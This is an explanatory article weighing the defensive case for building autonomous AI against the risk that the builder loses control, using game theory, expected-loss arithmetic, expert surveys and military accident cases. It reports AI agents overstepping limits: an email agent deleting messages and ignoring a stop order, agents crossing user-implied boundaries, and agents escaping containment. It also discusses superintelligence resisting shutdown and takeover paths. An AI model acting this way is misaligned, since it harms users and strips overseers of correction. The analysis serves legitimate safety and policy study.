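# Whether a defensive autonomous AI endangers its builder more than the threat it counters

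## The defensive argument and the objection to it

A state or company may build autonomous AI because it fears what a rival could do with such a system. This defensive argument is common in American writing on competition with China. Critics reply that competitive pressure makes a builder more likely to lose control of its own system, which may then endanger the builder more than the rival does.

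An autonomous AI pursues goals over many steps without a person approving each action. It might receive a task, break it into steps and carry them out through email, code or machinery, unlike a chatbot that answers a question and then waits. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI that completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks as a capable employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Much of the literature concerns even stronger systems, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans in every cognitive field, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

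### When a system exceeds its instructions

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the software condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages. Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to her computer.

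Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a system as aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. Yue's agent had no hostile aim, but it kept tidying the inbox after losing the limit she had set. Loss of control is a further and worse condition, in which the builder can no longer correct, restrain or shut down its system. Yue could not use her phone to stop the agent, but she could still use the computer.

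Her case is not isolated. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 286 tasks, each with a boundary implied by the user's request and a way to finish without crossing it. The agents crossed the boundary in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent, depending on the model, its settings and the software around it, and more reasoning effort barely changed the average. These figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers based the tasks on 44 documented cases of overstepping and built a source of pressure into every task.

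The same experiment illustrates, on a small scale, the alignment tax, which is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. But consulting takes up the user's time, and an agent that has to ask is less useful for autonomous work.

### A race between two players

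How much of that tax a builder will accept depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two states each choose between racing to build autonomous AI and holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show how advocates of racing see the situation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a trust dilemma describes it better. The table gives one state's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

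| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if both states hold back, each receives 3, but either could get 4 by racing alone, so mutual restraint is not stable. If both race, each receives 2, and neither will stop on its own because it would then receive 0. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in this game, even though both states would be better off if both held back.

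In the trust dilemma, mutual racing is again an equilibrium, since a state that stops alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, because a state that breaks away to race would get 2 instead of 10. Each state does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each believes the other will do.

### The case for building

The defensive argument has three premises and a conclusion.

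1. A rival will build autonomous AI.
2. In the rival's hands, that AI would be a grave threat to the builder.
3. Only comparable AI can counter it.

Therefore the builder must build autonomous AI, and quickly.

The main current statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May on AI competition between the United States and China. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it competes with the Chinese companies it writes about. *2028* notes that China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI, and estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead.

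Anthropic first describes the threat inside China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. In war, a state could deploy a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026 and that can find software flaws and chain them together on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model before an American laboratory did, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure further.

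The paper sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips and curbed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China doesn't match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to write the rules for AI and secure their networks, and the size of the lead deters aggression. In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but the state puts them to work faster across the economy and the armed forces. Chinese hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure around the world, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

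Anthropic asks for chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. That is a case for staying ahead, but it doesn't explain why the answer to a rival's AI has to be more AI. In his essay, Amodei considers whether countermeasures might be enough, such as drones to stop drones and better cyberdefence to stop hackers, and answers that these defences "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI". He defines powerful AI as able to work unsupervised for days or weeks, so the defence he has in mind is autonomous too. He thinks the matter is urgent because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull away and a country that starts late may never catch up.

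Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier and starker version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to confer a decisive advantage, one great enough to overcome all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could locate submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. He compares this advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 dead on its own side. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much. He also thinks China could close the gap by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms.

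The two statements differ on whether such a contest ends. Aschenbrenner foresees a point after which the loser cannot recover. Anthropic warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. A builder who accepts Aschenbrenner's view has much more reason to hurry than one who accepts Anthropic's.

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both treat the risks of a close race as a reason to get further ahead. Anthropic warns that in such a race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety, whereas a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei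 (2026) has since called for slower growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### The case against

Critics can accept every premise of the defensive argument. They dispute the step from "only comparable AI can counter the threat" to "build it", which assumes that a builder is safer with such a system than without one. They offer four premises against that assumption.

1. Hurried building lowers safety.
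2. An autonomous system strong enough to defend its builder is strong enough to harm it.
3. That harm may exceed the harm the system averts.
4. Building may also speed up the rival.

Therefore defensive building may leave the builder in more danger than it was in before.

Katzke and Futerman make this argument. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers could then destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. They add that such an advantage could arise only if capabilities grew extremely fast, because rivals would otherwise keep pace or intervene. Growth that fast, they argue, would also outpace control methods. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

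Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the haste of a race to draw money and researchers away from control and towards capability. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already built a formal model of teams that trade safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason more simply that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it.

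The third premise compares the danger from the builder's own system with the threat from the rival. Even with a working defence, the rival might still do grave harm, so the new danger should be weighed only against the reduction in the rival's threat. If that reduction is slight, the defence can leave the builder in more danger overall, even if loss of control is fairly unlikely.

The last premise concerns the rival's response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if one side races, the other is more likely to race too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

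Most of these critics write about AGI or superintelligence, but a builder might settle for something weaker. A system that only patches software flaws could do its owner less damage than one that commands an army, though it would also protect against less. The force of the objection against a particular project depends on how strong the defensive system has to be, which in turn depends on how strong a rival's AI must be to count as a grave threat.

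### What kind of claim each premise is

Several of the premises are empirical. What a rival's AI could do to a modern state, and whether anything short of comparable AI could stop it, are questions about technology. Evidence on whether haste lowers safety comes from how companies behave under competition, and evidence on whether a strong defensive system could harm its owner comes from how AI systems behave. Experiments on today's models bear on both questions only to the extent that their results carry over to much stronger systems.

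Two premises are strategic, because their truth depends on what each side expects of the other. One is that a rival will build autonomous AI. Whether the rival has the chips and engineers is a matter of fact, but whether it will use them may depend on what the builder does. This premise is in tension with the critics' claim that building speeds up the rival. If the rival will go as fast as it can regardless, the builder's restraint achieves nothing. If the rival is responding to the builder, the builder has created some of the threat that justifies the defence.

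Weighing one harm against another requires a value judgement. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. For a state that cares only about its own survival, however, being at an enemy's mercy is already the worst case, and human extinction is no worse. Two governments that rank these outcomes differently could reach opposite decisions even if they agreed on every probability.

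Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race. The moral claim requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world. Anthropic's paper makes both kinds of claim. It appeals to the security of the United States and its allies, and it says that democratically elected governments, rather than authoritarian ones, should be responsible for shaping the technology. A reader who rejects the moral claim can still accept the security argument, but assessing the builder's security then means counting the danger from its own system as well as the danger from the rival.

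## Comparing the danger of building with the danger of not building

A builder can compare the two dangers by multiplying the probability of each disaster by how bad it would be. A simple version needs five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the builder loses control of its own system |
| q0 | The chance of grave harm from the rival if the builder does not build |
| q1 | The residual threat: the chance that the rival still does grave harm when the builder has a defensive system under control |
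| Lc | How bad losing control would be for the builder |
| Lr | How bad grave harm from the rival would be for the builder |

A builder that holds back faces an expected loss of q0·Lr. A builder that goes ahead loses control with probability p and then suffers Lc. With probability 1 − p it keeps control, but the rival may still do it grave harm, which adds q1·Lr. Building is therefore the safer choice only if

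p·Lc + (1 − p)·q1·Lr < q0·Lr

If the left side is larger, building endangers the builder more than holding back does.

The inequality is a simplification that leaves out whatever AI might add to a country's wealth or health and treats each disaster as a single event that either happens or doesn't. The probabilities also have to cover the same period, so a builder can't compare a ten-year chance of losing control with a threat that the rival might take fifty years to develop.

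### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence. China would then either lose control of the system or gain a decisive advantage, and the American government considers these outcomes equally bad.

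In the inequality, p is 0.10, q0 is 0.20, and Lc equals Lr. The example mentions no residual threat, so q1 is zero. Building then has an expected loss of 0.10 Lr, which is lower than the 0.20 Lr for holding back. Katzke and Futerman accept this result and predict that a state concerned above all with its own survival would build, even though it would be risking everyone's survival. Their case against racing also relies on the dangers of war between great powers and the collapse of democracy at home, and on the chance that both sides would agree to hold back.

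Building can be the more dangerous choice if the defence leaves some of the rival threat in place. With a residual threat of q1, the left side of the inequality becomes 0.10 + 0.90·q1, which reaches 0.20 when q1 is about 11 per cent. A defence that cut the rival threat from 20 to 12 per cent would therefore leave the builder slightly worse off than no defence, because the danger from its own system would outweigh the reduction in that threat.

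The conclusion also depends on the two losses being equal. If there is no residual threat but losing control is more than twice as bad as subjection to the rival, 0.10·Lc exceeds 0.20·Lr and holding back is safer. Both thresholds, the 11 per cent and the factor of two, were calculated for this reference and do not come from Katzke and Futerman.

When both complications apply, a builder can accept less risk of losing control. With a residual threat of 5 per cent, holding back is safer once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as subjection. If k is the ratio Lc/Lr, building is no more dangerous than holding back when p is at most (q0 − q1)/(k − q1). The table applies this formula to a rival threat of 20 per cent.

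| Losing control compared with subjection | No residual threat | Residual threat 5% | Residual threat 10% | Residual threat 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| Twice as bad | 10% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Ten times as bad | 2% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A builder who puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent has a clear case for building only in the top row, and only if the defence removes nearly half of the rival threat. Someone who thinks losing control is ten times as bad would need the chance of it to be 2 per cent or less, even with a perfect defence.

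### Estimates of the chance of losing control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) gives three conditions for a loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm.

A strong defensive system would probably meet two of these conditions by design, because countering a rival's AI takes skill at planning and hacking, as well as access to networks or weapons. Most of the uncertainty about p would then concern the remaining condition, the system's tendencies. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to determine how the behaviour of today's models would carry over to stronger ones. Some of the experts they cite consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring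 will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because they could not work alone for long enough. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's containment had failed, but the company was still able to pause parts of its development work in response, so it had not fully lost control.

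Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate p, so published figures are opinions. The largest set of numerical answers comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, which asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives the median answer as 5 per cent in its *FAQ*. Another version of the question, which specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause, produced a median of 10 per cent, although this narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, and the discrepancy suggests that few of them held their figures firmly.

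AI Impacts regards the result as robust because four differently worded questions drew similar answers. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the framing of the questions skewed the answers. A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a question that suggested no danger, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concludes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are not. But people tend to answer an open question with what they think of first. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fraud or job losses, so the surveys do not contradict each other.

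The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published on 2 September 2026, is the most recent survey of people who work on defence. It surveyed American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Within ten years, 33 per cent expected AI to be operating beyond human control with no way to regain it. This is close to the event that p describes, but the figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. The survey closed before the summer's security incidents, which its lead author believes would have changed the answers.

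A few days later the subject reached a mass audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two 2026 Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected his estimate and others.

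| Person | Estimate | What the estimate is of |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI taking control from people |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", in no single agreed sense |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", in no single agreed sense |
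| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | "Doom", in no single agreed sense |

These people were not all estimating the same thing. Axios gives Hinton's range as the chance of extinction, but in an interview quoted by Fortune, he was talking about AI taking over, which people might survive. He called the number a "wild guess". According to GDN Online, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about systems that improve themselves. He did not explain how they would kill everyone.

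Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He gave no number, but he came closest to addressing the question a builder faces. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

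Christiano's statement, like p, is conditional on building. Most of the other figures are estimates of the chance of an AI disaster, whoever builds the system. They therefore include disasters caused by a rival's system, which belong in q0, and some include deliberate misuse. They also cover futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, so the same person's estimate for a builder that goes ahead could be higher. It could be higher still if competition leads a hurried builder to skimp on safety. The 10 per cent in Katzke and Futerman's example is within the range of informed opinion, but no survey has measured p for a particular defensive system.

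### How large the rival threat is

The threat from the rival, q0, is the chance that it builds the system multiplied by the chance that grave harm follows. Katzke and Futerman's 20 per cent covers only the first chance, since they assume that Chinese superintelligence would be a disaster for the United States either way. If the chance of disaster were only 50 per cent, q0 would fall to 10 per cent. A builder with a 10 per cent chance of losing control would then gain nothing from even a perfect defence.

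How much harm follows depends on how quickly AI changes military power. Anthropic expects this to take weeks, and notes that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this timetable in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which are technologies used across a whole economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and its main effects were in communication, transport and logistics, where they drew less attention than new weapons would have. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than other countries. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half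 the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies.

Ding also checked Anthropic's source for "weeks", a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have shortened the cycle of developing and testing equipment to a few weeks. Ding thinks commentators have exaggerated how much the drones used there rely on AI.

Ding concedes that AI could break the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development. As a counterexample, he cites an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising agents. Ding expects an army or an economy to need far longer to make such changes.

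His argument is more persuasive for armies than for hacking. An air force that adopts a new targeting system has to retrain crews and rewrite procedures, whereas a hacking group can start using a better model as soon as it has access. Anthropic's own example of speed is that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of those bugs just as fast. Ding thinks the Firefox work also showed that many of the systems were already fairly well protected, and he is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

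If Ding is right that adoption will be slow, q0 is small over the next few years and a builder has time to wait. But slow adoption would also delay the builder's own defence, so a hurried project might risk losing control well before it provided much protection.

The threat also depends on the number of rivals. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46 per cent of foreign policy experts expect only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expect that ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If it spreads, q0 becomes the chance that at least one of many actors does grave harm, and a defence designed to stay ahead of China would leave much of that threat in place.

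A builder can also reduce the rival threat, q0, without building anything. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2 per cent in 2027, and credits American export controls with holding China back. If tighter controls cut the rival threat from 20 to 10 per cent, the highest acceptable chance of losing control would also halve, assuming equal losses and a perfect defence. Anthropic wants chip controls to preserve an American lead, but more effective controls would also weaken the case for taking risks to stay ahead.

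The inequality treats q0 as independent of the builder's choice. American officials often reason the same way. Axios quotes a Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". But if the rival is partly responding to the builder, q0 is lower when the builder holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, holding back would be the safer choice if it brought the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent.

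### How much threat a defence would leave

Katzke and Futerman's example implies a perfect defence, but recent expert opinion gives little reason to assume one. The Institute for Security and Technology asked 42 cybersecurity experts extra questions. Eighty-one per cent said all defensive capabilities were very likely to improve, yet 57 per cent expected the balance to shift towards attackers in the near term. Among 25 experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 52 per cent thought AI more helpful to attackers and only 12 per cent thought defenders had the advantage. These groups are small, and the institute did not ask them for a value of q1, but their answers suggest that a country could have excellent defensive AI and still be vulnerable. The residual threat also includes harm that the project provokes, such as a strike on the builder's data centres before the system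 is ready.

A more powerful system might leave less of the threat in place. The decisive advantage that Leopold Aschenbrenner describes, if a state could obtain it, would bring q1 close to zero. But a system that powerful would also do more damage if it escaped, so Lc would rise.

The same trade-off can favour a modest system. Suppose a tool that finds and patches software flaws cuts the chance of subjection by a rival only from 20 to 15 per cent, and that losing control of the tool would be a tenth as bad as subjection. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the expected loss from building it is 0.01 + 0.135, or 0.145 Lr, compared with 0.20 Lr from not building. A superintelligent system with the same residual threat and the same chance of losing control would increase the expected loss, because losing control of it would be at least as bad as subjection.

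### Whether extinction is worse than domination

For the strongest systems, the comparison may depend mainly on how much worse human extinction would be than subjection to a rival. Katzke and Futerman treat the two as equally bad because they adopt, for the sake of argument, the realist theory of international relations, in which subjection is the worst outcome for a state.

Katzke and Futerman discuss an objection from the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity is a threat to every state. In his view, governments' failure to act accordingly is a problem for realism. Katzke and Futerman agree that extinction would destroy the state too, but point out that a government may still risk it to avoid a more probable threat to its own survival, as in their example.

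Arthur Compton expressed the opposite view when he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the atomic bomb. Taken literally, this rules out any risk of extinction to escape subjection, which makes Lc infinitely larger than Lr. Under a milder version, in which extinction is a thousand times as bad as subjection and losing control means extinction, a 20 per cent chance of subjection by a rival would still justify at most a 0.02 per cent chance of losing control.

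The argument for Compton's view is that a conquered people may regain its freedom, and its descendants may live well, whereas extinction rules out both. This argument is weaker if AI makes subjection permanent. A regime that automated its repression, as Anthropic fears, might be very hard to overthrow, and subjection to it would be a greater loss than earlier conquests were.

Losing control would not necessarily mean extinction either. Bengio and colleagues describe outcomes that vary in severity, the most extreme being the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, so Lc is an average over these outcomes. Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as subjection, and every other loss of control is as bad as subjection. If one loss of control in ten ends in extinction, Lc is 1.9 times Lr, just under the ratio of two above which holding back is safer in Katzke and Futerman's example. If two in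 ten do, the ratio is 2.8 and holding back is safer. People who agree on how bad extinction would be can therefore still disagree about whether to build, if they disagree about how often a loss of control would lead to extinction.

The Institute for Security and Technology asked respondents to compare the probability of an AI catastrophe with the highest risk they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 million people. Forty per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause one by 2050, and 61 per cent put the probability at or above their limit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, supported the survey. The question covered AI catastrophes of every origin, so a respondent who feared a rival's AI-designed bioweapon could give the same answer as one who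 feared an American system escaping control, although only the second fear is a reason not to build.

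## How an autonomous defence can harm the side that built it

Loss of control is only one way a defensive system can hurt its owner. The system can malfunction, failing at the task its developers set. People with authority over it can misuse it against their own country or company. It can also be misaligned, meaning it competently pursues a goal its developers never intended. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the system would do if all its information were correct.

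| Kind of harm | What goes wrong | What the system does with correct information | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | It fails at the intended task | Performs the task properly | Switching it off and repairing it |
| Misuse by insiders | Someone in authority gives it a harmful task | Carries out the harmful task | Other people with the power to block the order |
| Misalignment | It pursues an unintended goal | Pursues that goal more effectively | Switching it off, if the owner still can |

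The previous section's comparison of expected losses included only loss of control. A fuller comparison would add the harm from malfunctions and misuse.

The size of the harm depends partly on how soon someone can intervene. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre (2016) defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do after it fails and before a person can correct it. A weapon that waits for approval before each attack gives its operator a chance to notice the fault. A fully autonomous one might keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type shared the fault, a whole force could fail at once.

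Scharre calls any departure from the operator's intention a loss of control, however brief. That definition covers even trivial faults, such as a toaster burning bread. Critics of building defensive AI are worried about a more serious loss of control, which the builder cannot reverse.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed everyone aboard.

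On 24 March a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft should have exposed the mistake, but it performed badly, as it had in many training exercises. According to Scharre, the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each shot. The operator trusted the classification and approved the shot.

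Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires without further instruction, and one of them fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Scharre reports that Army investigators never established why it hit the jet.

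Both shootings were malfunctions. The designers wanted the Patriot to destroy enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, and there is no sign that the software was directed at anything else. It would have had nothing to shoot at if it had identified the Tornado correctly and had not reported a false missile. The shootings were not misuse, because nobody in the chain of command wanted to hit an ally. As Defense One (2015) noted, the crews could physically reach the weapon and disable it to prevent further mistakes, so there was no lasting loss of control.

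The line is harder to draw for software that learns its goals through training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still find its way around, but it had learned the wrong goal. Summer Yue's email agent falls between this agent and the Patriot. A memory fault seems to have removed her instruction to wait, and the agent carried on competently with the rest of its task.

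The Patriot's record also shows that testing can reveal little about rare failures. Two of the system's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 per cent, were with allied aircraft. But the Army had 60 batteries in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory board put the number of possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions. At such a low rate of failure, the system could have passed thousands of tests without the problem appearing.

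Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where firing at the wrong target mattered less than missing a real one. The Patriot operated in crowded airspace, where misidentifications were much more likely. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against heavy reliance on the automatic mode, but the Army, pleased with the Patriot's performance in the Gulf War, then reduced its crews' training and experience. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that governments and companies will become complacent in the same way if their first attempts to align very capable AI seem to work.

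Commanders made the Patriot safer for allied pilots by accepting a greater risk from enemy missiles. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get that permission. Hawley says the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

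### Misuse by insiders

A system that works perfectly and obeys its operators can still harm the country that built it if they turn it against fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage over foreign armies would also make whoever directed the system far stronger than the rest of the country, whether that was a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment. A coup would then be much more likely to succeed. A race to build such a system adds to the danger because developers would work quickly and in secret, with little scrutiny from legislators or the public.

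Soldiers can refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would likewise need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. This safeguard could make the system harder to control, because it might also refuse orders for bad reasons. Developers would have to get the principles right before anyone relied on them.

For a government, being overthrown with its own defensive AI could be as bad as losing control of the AI. Bengio and colleagues would not count a coup as loss of control, because they reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control. Aligning the AI more closely with its operators' wishes would not prevent a coup, and might help the plotters by giving them a more dependable weapon.

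Insiders could also try to remove human control altogether. Bengio and colleagues mention people with malicious motives and people who believe that AI should be free of human control, but do not know how common such people are or whether such people could direct future systems.

### Danzig on superiority and accidents

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that military superiority is not the same as security. To stay ahead, armed forces adopt new, complex and opaque technologies that interact in ways nobody has seen before. He expects this to cause accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage, and concludes that on a number of occasions the American national security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

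Danzig argues that deterrence, which supporters of technological superiority often cite as a benefit, does nothing to prevent accidents, because it works on people who are deciding whether to attack. Rivals also tend to acquire new technologies soon after the leader does, and may spend less on safety. A computer virus or pathogen that escaped from a rival's laboratory could then harm the country the rival was trying to match.

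Accidents can also arise between systems that work as intended on their own. On 6 May 2010 an automated share trade interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Scharre argues that this problem is worse in war than in most other settings, because an enemy is looking for ways to make a system fail, including by feeding it false data.

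Scharre and Danzig disagree about how much human supervision helps. Scharre sees a person who must approve each attack as a natural fail-safe. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Danzig thinks keeping people "in the loop" offers little benefit, and less as time goes on.

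The operator in the Tornado case could also have questioned the machine but did not. Hawley found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. With a badly trained crew, he says, an automated system is in practice fully automatic. Yet he accepts that some defences need a high degree of autonomy, because people who had to approve every shot could not keep up with a mass missile attack.

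Danzig only partly supports the objection to defensive building. He believes nobody can estimate these risks reliably, so his argument cannot establish that they exceed the danger of falling behind. He also does not ask the United States to give up its lead. He wants it to design systems that do less damage when they fail, prepare for accidents, and work with its opponents on shared controls and incident reporting. Some of the accidents he predicts would end once somebody found the fault, as the Patriot shootings did, but a superintelligence with its own aims might not give its owner the chance to find and correct a fault.

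### From decisive advantage to loss of control

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this assumption is true, loss of control is also more dangerous and more likely. Their argument has five steps.

1. A system that confers a decisive advantage can overpower the armed forces of great powers.
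2. If its owner lost control of such a system, it could overpower the owner too.
3. A decisive advantage requires the system to improve faster than rivals can respond.
4. At that speed, developers have little time to work out how to control each stronger version.
5. A race makes this worse by drawing people and money away from control.

A system that could defeat foreign armies might not be able to defeat its owner, who holds the data centres and the power supply and could try to switch it off. Rendall and colleagues consider it a fallacy to rely on this. A superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent a shutdown, because it could achieve almost nothing once switched off, and it would be far cleverer than the people attempting one. The owner's position would also weaken as it put the system to use, because the system would need access to weapons and networks outside the data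 centre to defeat a great power. Katzke and Futerman note that nuclear weapons depend on people to operate them, whereas superintelligence would be so valuable to an army partly because it could act without people.

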